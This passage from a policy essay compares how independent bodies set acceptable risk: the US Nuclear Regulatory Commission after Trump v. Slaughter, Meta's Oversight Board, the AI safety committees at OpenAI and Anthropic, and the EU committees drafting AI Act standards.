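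Roberts based part of his argument on the FTC's vague mandate. Congress told the agency to give content to what he called the "startlingly abstract" idea of unfair or deceptive practices, and he considered fleshing out such a law to be executive power. He thus accepted that people who apply vague standards make policy, and concluded that an elected president must therefore control them. On that reasoning, the president must control a commission that decides what protection is "adequate" as much as one that decides what is "unfair".

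The NRC was not a party to the case, but it also makes rules, hears cases and enforces the law. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the three dissenting justices named it among the agencies whose heads a president could now remove without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of such commissions at will. It adds that the Court did not decide whether a president can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint. That may matter for the NRC's licensing boards, because the commission appoints their judges.

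The NRC took presidents' wishes into account even when its commissioners were formally protected from dismissal. In December 1977 it suspended its decisions on recycling plutonium from spent fuel for about two years. According to a court ruling reproduced in Open Casebook's *Nuclear Regulation*, it did so partly in deference to President Carter, who wanted to delay recycling while he pursued an international initiative. The commissioners could reasonably have thought a president knew more than they did about foreign policy, but Carter still got the delay he wanted without dismissing anyone.

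### Licensing and radiation standards by late 2026

By the first anniversary of Executive Order 14300, the NRC had approved construction of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, the first such permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, and had extended the licence of the Robinson plant in under 12 months. In March 2026 it also completed a new licensing route for advanced reactors. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants who use this route propose their own risk measures and targets. This shifts some of the work of defining "adequate" from the NRC to the companies, though their proposals still need the NRC's approval.

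A rule published on 3 November 2026 also limits hearings to 18 months for complex cases, 12 for simpler ones and six for the simplest. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), a hearing will start soon after a board accepts an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. Objectors will get an answer sooner, but they may have to argue before they have seen the staff's full analysis. The test for accepting an objection has not changed.

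The largest change to a standard is the NRC's July 2026 proposal to abolish the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). For about 50 years, plants have had to meet this requirement as well as stay below fixed dose limits. The proposal would keep the main limits of 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to telling motorists on a 55-mile-an-hour road to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Kaplow's case for rules over standards applies here, because designers who know the limit can plan their shielding around it.

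The comparison is weaker than it looks. The NRC still assumes that every extra dose adds some risk, so a limit is only the highest dose it will allow. On a common estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer for every 100 rem, a person exposed to the public limit for a year would have a risk of fatal cancer of about 5 in 100,000. That is 25 times the 1986 cancer goal, though the limit applies to the most exposed person and the goal to the average one. ALARA put pressure on owners to stay well below the limit.

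Owners have other reasons to keep doses low. The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) notes that work in areas with more radiation takes longer and costs more, and reports that the NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits. The proposal would also require owners to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. But The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that Edwin Lyman of UCS told Reuters the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. If the rule takes effect in 2027, records of workers' doses should eventually show whether those doses rose and whether they stayed far below the limits.

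The proposal is also a small test of strategic behaviour. Trump's order had told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption that no dose is completely safe. The NRC gave way on ALARA, which is a policy, but it kept the scientific assumption because the evidence did not support a safe threshold, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The commissioners may have been anticipating the courts, where a rule that ignored the evidence would have been harder to defend. Fear of dismissal need not explain why they gave way on ALARA, since Trump chose Nieh as chairman and Nieh may simply agree with him about it.

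Staff cuts may affect safety more than any of these rules. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). In 1961 the Supreme Court had counted that committee's public reports among the public's safeguards against an unsafe licence.

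### Independent experts or an elected president

The best argument for presidential control is that nuclear engineers, like the scientists on the invented board, have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. In *Slaughter*, Roberts argued that when one person is responsible, the public knows whom to blame. He added that agencies free of the president's control are still political, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

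Supporters of control also argue that an independent regulator is too cautious. The public blames it for an accident, but not for pollution from a coal plant that stays open because nobody built a reactor. Trump pointed out in his order that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two of those approved since have entered commercial operation. That is weak evidence against the NRC, because high construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged utilities from building.

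The best argument for independence is that voters can't judge how well a president handles a risk that rarely leads to an accident. One of the NRC's benchmarks is that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years. If all of the roughly 95 American reactors were at that level, the chance of at least one such accident in a four-year term would be about 4%. If looser rules doubled the risk, the chance would be about 7%. The president would get the credit for cheaper electricity and still have a 93% chance of leaving office without such an accident. Over 40 years, the same change would raise the chance of an accident from about 32% to 53%.

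Majone's credibility argument for delegation applies to the NRC because its commissioners have fixed terms and face less pressure than a president to relax the rules before the next election. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) accepts the Court's view that expert agencies have become too hard for outsiders to understand, but argues that the Court's remedy weakens expert government just as new risks, including advanced AI, make it more necessary.

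The case for political control of officials is stronger when they choose the acceptable level of risk than when they judge whether a particular plant meets it. Congress could write the level into the statute and have experts who are protected from removal apply it. But after *Slaughter* it probably can't protect those experts if they also issue rules and penalties.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other limits on a president's control, such as requiring more than a simple majority for a commission to act. The NRC needs only three members present to do business, and a president's party can hold three seats. If Congress required four votes to weaken a safety standard, at least one would have to come from outside that party. But the president would still nominate that member, and an empty seat could block the change, much as vacancies stopped appeals at the WTO.

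## Meta's Oversight Board and the safety committees of AI companies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board began hearing cases in 2020. Unlike the nuclear regulator, it has no legal authority. Meta funds the Board, writes most of the rules it applies, and has promised to follow its rulings. OpenAI and Anthropic have also set up bodies to check their own safety decisions, but those bodies have published much less about their work. The Board's record is therefore the better guide to how review works when the company under review has designed the process.

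### The charter and the money

Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), members decide whether Meta's treatment of a post was consistent with the company's content policies and values. They must also pay particular attention to human rights norms that protect free expression. The policies can be detailed, but the values are words such as "Voice", "Safety" and "Dignity". Meta puts free expression first, though the charter accepts that speech can conflict with safety or dignity. When the policies leave a case open, the Board makes policy in the first sense, because it has to weigh these values against each other and its earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" in similar cases.

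Meta chose the Board's first co-chairs and then picked the other members with them. A committee of the Board now finds candidates, the members vote on them, and a group of trustees formally appoints the winners. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) make renewal automatic for anyone who has fulfilled their contract. The trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

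Meta also selects the trustees, who manage the trust that pays the members. The trust can't make a member's pay depend on how she votes. Meta had to give the trust at least six years of funding in advance and can't take the money back, but Meta sets later funding after reading the trust's reports on how well the Board operates. A member who rules against Meta therefore has little reason to fear for her job, but the Board as a whole will eventually need more money from the company it criticises.

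Outsiders can't easily test whether this dependence, or members' own politics, affects the Board's decisions, because the Board doesn't publish the names of the members on each panel. It normally assigns five members to a case at random, and random assignment let Sunstein and his co-authors compare American appeal judges.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

Meta has seven days to carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post, unless doing so would break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for example, the Board found that Meta should remove a deepfake of a British local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether treating them the same way is feasible. If the Board recommends changing a policy or the way moderators apply it, Meta must respond publicly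 within 60 days but may reject the recommendation.

A ruling on one video does little for billions of users unless Meta also changes a policy or a system, so the Board's influence depends mostly on its recommendations. The published figures on those are hard to interpret. The Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), a web page that the Board was still updating in September 2026, reports that the Board has made more than 250 recommendations and that Meta has implemented or is working on 60% of them. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. The Board's total may be out of date.

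In its table *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated on 5 June 2026, Meta often marks advice as "in progress" when it is still deciding whether to follow it. The table shows 21 responses from roughly the first five months of 2026. Meta promised to follow the advice fully in 4 cases and partly in 9. It said it already did what the Board wanted in 4 more, was still studying 3 and refused 1, a request for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. Meta's appendix covering late 2025 lists 43 recommendations about its policies, of which it had completed 6, was working on 34 and classed 3 as long-term. The appendix may leave out recommendations that Meta finished earlier.

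The Board and Meta both benefit from a high figure, because the Board wants to look influential and Meta wants to look responsive. For some recommendations, the Board sets its own test of completion, such as seeing Meta's internal documents, but the public can't check the result.

Neither organisation's headline figures include how often the Board overturns Meta. A reversal rate would be misleading because some of the Board's rulings are summary decisions, which it issues only when Meta has already admitted its mistake. Suppose the Board publishes 30 summary decisions and 20 full decisions in a year, and rules against Meta in half of the full ones. It would have overturned 40 of Meta's 50 original decisions, or 80%, but only 50% of those Meta was still defending.

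### The Trump suspension

On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video telling the rioters to go home and adding, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook (now Meta) removed the video and a later post and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely". Two weeks later it asked the Oversight Board whether that decision had been right and for advice on suspending political leaders.

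The Board answered that May in *Former President Trump's suspension*. It agreed that both posts broke Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence, and that the continuing danger justified the restriction. But it rejected the indefinite penalty. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or close it permanently, and its policies did not describe a suspension with no end date and no criteria for ending it. The Board accused Facebook of imposing a "vague, standardless penalty" and then referring the case to avoid its own responsibilities. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty and justify it under rules that applied to other users too.

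Clegg (2021), responding for Facebook in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, noted that the Board had not specified how long the penalty should last. In June 2021 Facebook published a scale of penalties of up to two years for public figures during civil unrest, and gave Trump the maximum. It restored his accounts in early 2023. The Board had made Facebook replace an open-ended punishment with a written rule, but Facebook chose the penalty lengths and wrote the rule after the conduct it was punishing.

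The Board explained that Facebook's job was to create penalties and the Board's was to check them against the company's rules, values and human rights commitments. Appeal courts often send a decision back to an agency for a similar reason. The Board also had a strategic reason to send the decision back, because it was only a few months old and would have made powerful enemies whether it banned Trump permanently or restored his accounts. The ruling fits either explanation. The Board also publicly rebuked Meta, which funds it, and this is some evidence that it wasn't simply deferring to the company.

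The case also showed how much the Board depends on Meta for evidence. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. The unanswered questions included how the design of Facebook's news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The bylaws allow such refusals when Meta itself decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need the information.

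### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech, for instance by letting users call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Meta can't amend the Board's charter without the agreement of a majority of the Board and a majority of the trustees. But its content policies are not part of the charter, so it could change them without asking anyone.

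In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily, without showing that it had first studied their effect on human rights. It asked the company to assess the risks to LGBT people and to people in poorer regions, and to report its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy. More than a year later, Meta still listed all these requests under "Assessing Feasibility".

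The Board had more success with the expansion of Community Notes to other countries. Meta asked the Board which factors to consider, and in June 2026 agreed to follow part of its advice. Meta had already decided to use the notes, and the Board was helping it work out where they might be dangerous.

This is fairly strong evidence that the Board has little influence over a change its creator strongly wants, though Meta might have gone further if nobody had been watching. Human rights norms are the only part of the Board's standard that Meta can't edit. But Meta accepted them voluntarily, and the charter emphasises the harm of removing speech, so it is less useful to people who think Meta now leaves too much up.

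The Board also has little power over failures in Meta's systems. On 20 October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement by its co-chairs about Meta's handling of elections. According to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026), the Board found recurrent failures in the United States and Brazil and again called on Meta to keep its promises to make fewer mistakes. The day before, Brazil's top electoral court had given Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating the two presidential candidates equally. Brazilian law allowed the court to set that deadline, whereas the Board could only hope that publicity would embarrass the company.

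### Safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee reviews the safety of major models and can delay a release until OpenAI has addressed its concerns. The board appoints the committee's members from among its own directors. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for a committee of this kind, which is unlikely to be much more independent than the board that chooses it.

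The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee when OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025. As a condition of not opposing the plan, they required OpenAI to keep the committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the company and to let it halt a release even when the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI therefore can't remove the committee's power simply by loosening those thresholds, and the attorneys general can take the company to court if it breaks these commitments.

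The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023, can influence releases only indirectly, by electing some of the company's directors. The number it can elect was due to grow over time to a majority of the board. These directors could, in principle, replace a chief executive who insisted on releasing a dangerous model. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their successors. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

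The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, choosing the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It is much harder to find out whether either body has affected a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether his committee had ever halted one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. That may be too strict, because developers who expect the committee to object may fix a model before submitting it, and an effective veto would then rarely be needed. But a committee that approves everything would also have few vetoes on record. The paper therefore proposes counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A company could publish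 that number without revealing anything about its models.

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories, but the paper points out that the companies still control the terms of such work.

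### What the companies' safety policies commit them to

A review body can hold a company to its policy only if the policy is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

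The companies did especially badly on stating how much risk they would accept, with all of them scoring below 25%. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Some companies also weakened their commitments when they revised their policies, without clearly explaining why.

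These scores rate documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its policy. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so the criteria were not impossibly strict.

A safety committee whose policy bars "unacceptable" risk has to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, like the hypothetical board. An executive who wants the release to go ahead can then object that the policy doesn't support the committee's decision.

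### When the company can change the rules

The main weakness of review that a company sets up for itself is that the company can change the policy its reviewers apply, and a more precise policy would not prevent this. Suppose a developer's policy forbids releasing a model with more than a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. Its safety committee estimates the risk at 1.5% and refuses to approve the release. The developer then raises the limit to 2%, and the committee has to approve the same model on the same evidence, even though nobody has pressured or replaced its members.

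Other adjudicators face this danger, but the people who can rewrite their standards usually have to persuade someone else first. The three NAFTA governments had to agree to narrow "fair and equitable treatment". Congress would have to pass a law to change the "adequate protection" standard. A company usually needs only its own board's approval to change the standards it sets.

This can happen without any dispute over a particular model, as it did at Anthropic. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise in a new version of the policy, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

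The company argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. It had hoped its policy would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar limits, but governments had done less than it expected. It also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements on its own.

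These are serious reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that by September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly calling the pace of progress too fast while insisting that none of them could slow down alone. Keeping a promise would do little to protect anyone if it only handed the lead to a more reckless rival. But competition already existed in 2023, and a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If the company can withdraw the promise once that disadvantage becomes clear, outsiders should not have relied on it much.

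The new condition also has a flaw that Stelling and colleagues had found in other policies that measure risk relative to competitors. If three developers are roughly level and each will pause only when it has a significant lead, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models become. The word "significant" is also open-textured, and Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could not veto the change. Under Anthropic's procedures, the board approves revisions to the policy after consulting the trustees. The Trust's influence came from the directors it had elected, who may have found the company's reasons convincing.

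The law does little to stop companies from weakening their policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A developer that changes its policy substantially has to publish its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The fines may encourage companies to promise less, since a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can be fined for breaking.

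To make its promises credible, a company could require its review body's consent before weakening them, as Meta does for the Board's charter but not for Meta's content policies. It could also apply a weaker policy only to models it starts training after the change. The committee would then judge each model by the rules in force when its training began, so the company couldn't avoid an unfavourable review of a model by rewriting the policy.

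## The European committees that write AI standards

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets binding duties for companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money. Companies can't withdraw from these duties the way Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. One duty is to reduce a system's risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the Act doesn't define how much risk that is. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that turn such duties into technical requirements. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards.

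### From the law to a standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements for products, and standards organisations have filled in the details. For AI, the Commission first sent CEN and CENELEC a request in 2023 and revised it in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft, the public can comment on it, and national standards bodies vote. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. Once it is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act.

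A company may prove its compliance without following the standard, but few will want to, because a company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined as much as €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, the company checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. National authorities can investigate later, and can act against a dangerous system even if it follows every standard. The standards don't cover the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission oversees those models itself, with the help of a code of practice.

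### A draft without a level of risk

JTC 21's draft standard on risk management (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) requires companies to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Companies would therefore decide what counts as "acceptable", a question the legislators had left to the standard.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs through a screening program, and 1,000 of them are disabled. The program wrongly rejects 5% of the disabled applicants (50 people) and 2% of the others (180 people). One company requires that no group's error rate exceed another's by more than one percentage point, so it has to fix the program. A second company accepts any program that wrongly rejects fewer than 3% of qualified applicants overall. The overall rate is 2.3%, so it can start selling. Both criteria are objective, since anyone with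 the data can check them, but they reflect different views of fairness. The second company would have to document how it chose its criterion, and it might still break discrimination law, but the draft sets no numerical threshold that its program would fail.

The sentence about risk levels follows the international standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, almost word for word. Makers of medical devices have worked this way for years, but an outside body has to approve most of the riskier devices before anyone can sell them. The maker of a hiring program usually chooses its own criterion and decides for itself whether the program meets it.

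The draft does make some value judgements. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and counts damage to property or the environment only when it affects those. It leaves out risks to the company. That choice was contested because many companies had hoped to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI that auditors in the United States and elsewhere also use. The European Commission ruled that standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard and the Act differed fundamentally on what "risk" means.

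The draft also treats every risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. Engineers are used to assessing injuries this way, but the approach fits fundamental rights less well, since a court reviewing discrimination normally asks whether someone can justify the unequal treatment, however rare it is. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with rights, but CEN and CENELEC label it "informative", so companies don't have to follow it. The trade union confederation ETUC notes in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the draft does explicitly consider the needs of vulnerable people.

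A third choice is easy to miss because it is made in a definition. Companies must take account of the "state of the art", which the draft defines as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", not necessarily including the latest experimental research. If a new technique would halve a program's errors but hardly anyone uses it yet, a company can argue that it doesn't have to either. Industry's existing practices therefore help to set the standard of care. The definition means companies don't have to adopt unproven methods, but it also gives them little reason to be the first to adopt a better one.

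The Commission's checklist for standards may push drafters towards this kind of text. It requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and also to avoid interpreting the law. These requirements conflict for a word like "acceptable", because setting a level would mean interpreting the Act, while setting none would leave the choice to companies. No single level would suit every use either, since one document has to cover exam grading, border control and power grids. JTC 21 could have set different levels for different uses, but its members would have had to agree on each one.

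### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including all 27 EU states. Germany's is DIN, a private association. The national bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards, and the bodies themselves vote on the final text, with larger countries' votes counting for more. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which favours organisations that can spare staff for years of meetings.

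The most widely quoted figures on membership come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses technology companies of writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, so the group had to identify them itself. It found 143 members of JTC 21, 55% of whom worked for companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The press article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* adds that 16% were academics and 9% represented civil society.

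According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, so the Observatory had classified fewer than half of them. If the total was 300 and the employers of the other 157 are unknown, the true corporate share could be anywhere from 26% to 79%. The unclassified experts may also differ from the rest, for instance if people from large companies are more likely to advertise their committee work.

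The European Commission reports a different result from a questionnaire inside JTC 21, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that outsiders can't open, and the Commission doesn't say how many people answered. The two counts may be compatible, because a self-employed consultant might call herself independent while the Observatory would count her with the consultancies. The Observatory has asked the Commission to make consultants name their clients, which would settle the question.

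The number of seats is a poor measure of influence. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the French company Mistral, and found an imbalance of influence in the committees. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, trade unions, environmentalists and small businesses. They can take part in discussions but cannot vote. For all their standards work, including AI, the consumer group ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' ETUC €366,000. Some of them do have influence. The small-business group chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management, and ANEC says it helped with the quality management standard from the beginning.

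The Commission and the standards bodies defend industry's role on grounds of expertise and consensus. The Commission argues that turning legal duties into specifications takes people who build such systems, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This argument is convincing for questions such as how to log a system's decisions or measure its error rate, but much less convincing for how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

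In standards work, consensus means that no important interest keeps opposing a text. This gives some protection to a trade unionist on a committee full of company engineers, because the chair has to deal with her objection before moving on. But it protects a company in the same way. Members who disagree about what level to set can often agree on a procedure for choosing one.

JTC 21 makes policy when it defines risk or the state of the art, since its definitions will guide thousands of later assessments. Outsiders can't tell whether its members vote in their employers' interests, because its working documents are confidential and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what. The platform the committee uses lists only which national body appointed each expert, so even the Commission can't look up the experts' employers there.

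### What the Commission and the courts can do

The Commission's strongest control is its power to refuse to cite a standard. Without the citation, following the standard brings no presumption of compliance, and a company has little reason to buy the document. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers without a vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and how they fitted together. Drafters who want their work cited have to take such comments seriously. They are acting strategically, as judges and commissioners do, though here the law intends them to anticipate the Commission's possible refusal.

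Once the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or any member state can formally object that it falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Writing specifications would take staff and time, and would make the Commission openly responsible for the choices in them.

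It has been reluctant to accept that responsibility, and in January 2025 it told the Observatory that it was not responsible for the technical content of standards. The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. When she opened an inquiry that September, her office pointed out that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

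The inquiry relied on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice. The company, an Irish builder, had sued its supplier of crushed stone after pyrite in the stone cracked the floors of a youth centre it had built in Dublin. The Court held that the harmonised standard for the stone was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, and that it could therefore interpret the standard. The judges based this partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the result.

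In its 2026 reply to Anjinho, the Commission accepted that duty but maintained that it could not interfere with the technical content of a standard that met the law's requirements. If choosing an acceptable level of risk counts as technical content, no public authority makes that choice before a product goes on sale. *James Elliott* lets judges interpret the words of a standard, but they can't interpret a risk level that the standard doesn't state.

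In a second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ordered the Commission to disclose harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, that two campaign groups had requested. The Commission had refused because of copyright, but the Court held that people have an overriding interest in reading the law that applies to them. Companies and citizens can use the ruling to request any AI standard the Commission has cited, although DIN still sells the German edition of the first one from €149.80, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

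The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the public's right of access doesn't cover drafts, minutes or the drafters' names. This is a defensible reading of a case about finished standards, but it gives people full access only after the committee has made its choices. The public comment period partly makes up for this, since anyone can respond to a draft, although it doesn't reveal which options the drafters had already rejected or who had opposed those options.

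### Late standards and postponed duties

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Commission wanted the standards more than a year earlier. By autumn 2025 none was ready. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft after a favourable vote at the comment stage, without a second vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

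According to the law firm CMS, several members of JTC 21 warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus. Their objection has some merit, because consensus was the main answer to the charge of corporate dominance. A small drafting group gives its members more influence, and skipping the second vote removes a chance to reject changes that drafters make after the comments. But most of the experts had already had years to reach agreement.

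Even the faster procedure was too slow. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect six days before the duties would have applied. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delayed standards as one reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

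| Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Approved in June, cited by the Commission, in effect since 14 October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft; public comment in Germany closed on 11 November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Still a draft in June |

EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It sets out how companies should organise their procedures for complying with the Act. The standard on acceptable risk is still unfinished.

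The delay had the same effect as a decision to leave applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months. Some will go without it for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements.

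This doesn't mean anyone on JTC 21 stalled on purpose. The Commission sent its first request before the Act was final and replaced it two years later. Standards committees had little experience with fundamental rights, and many of the experts had other jobs. Legislators also had a good reason to delay the Act's duties. Companies told Kilian and colleagues they needed at least 12 months to comply with a standard, so applying the duties in August 2026 would have exposed companies to large fines under requirements nobody had spelled out.

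Legislators could control who would gain from further delay. In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by the present dates at the latest. Experts whose employers preferred to wait would have had a reason to keep objecting, much as a government that has lost a case at the WTO benefits from an empty Appellate Body. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, companies will face the duties without a presumption of compliance, so they now have a reason to help finish the drafts.

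That incentive works only if companies believe the dates will hold. To give companies 12 months with the risk-management standard before December 2027, CEN and CENELEC would have had to publish it by the start of December 2026, only three weeks after the German comment period ended. Companies may well ask for another postponement, and the first one gives them reason to hope they will get it.

To find out whether delay was a tactic, an outsider would compare the objections that held up each draft with the interests of the people who raised them. The minutes that would show this are confidential. In November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), but an Ombudsman's requests aren't binding.

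## The European Commission's power to judge systemic risk in AI models

The European Commission has avoided choosing how much risk is acceptable in high-risk systems such as hiring software. It can't avoid that choice as easily for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises the companies that provide these models, and it must judge whether the most capable models pose a "systemic risk". Its AI Office does most of this work. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

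### What makes a risk systemic

In finance, systemic risk usually means the danger that one failure, such as a bank's collapse, will spread through the whole system. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that the AI Act uses the term more broadly, to include harm that models do to society.

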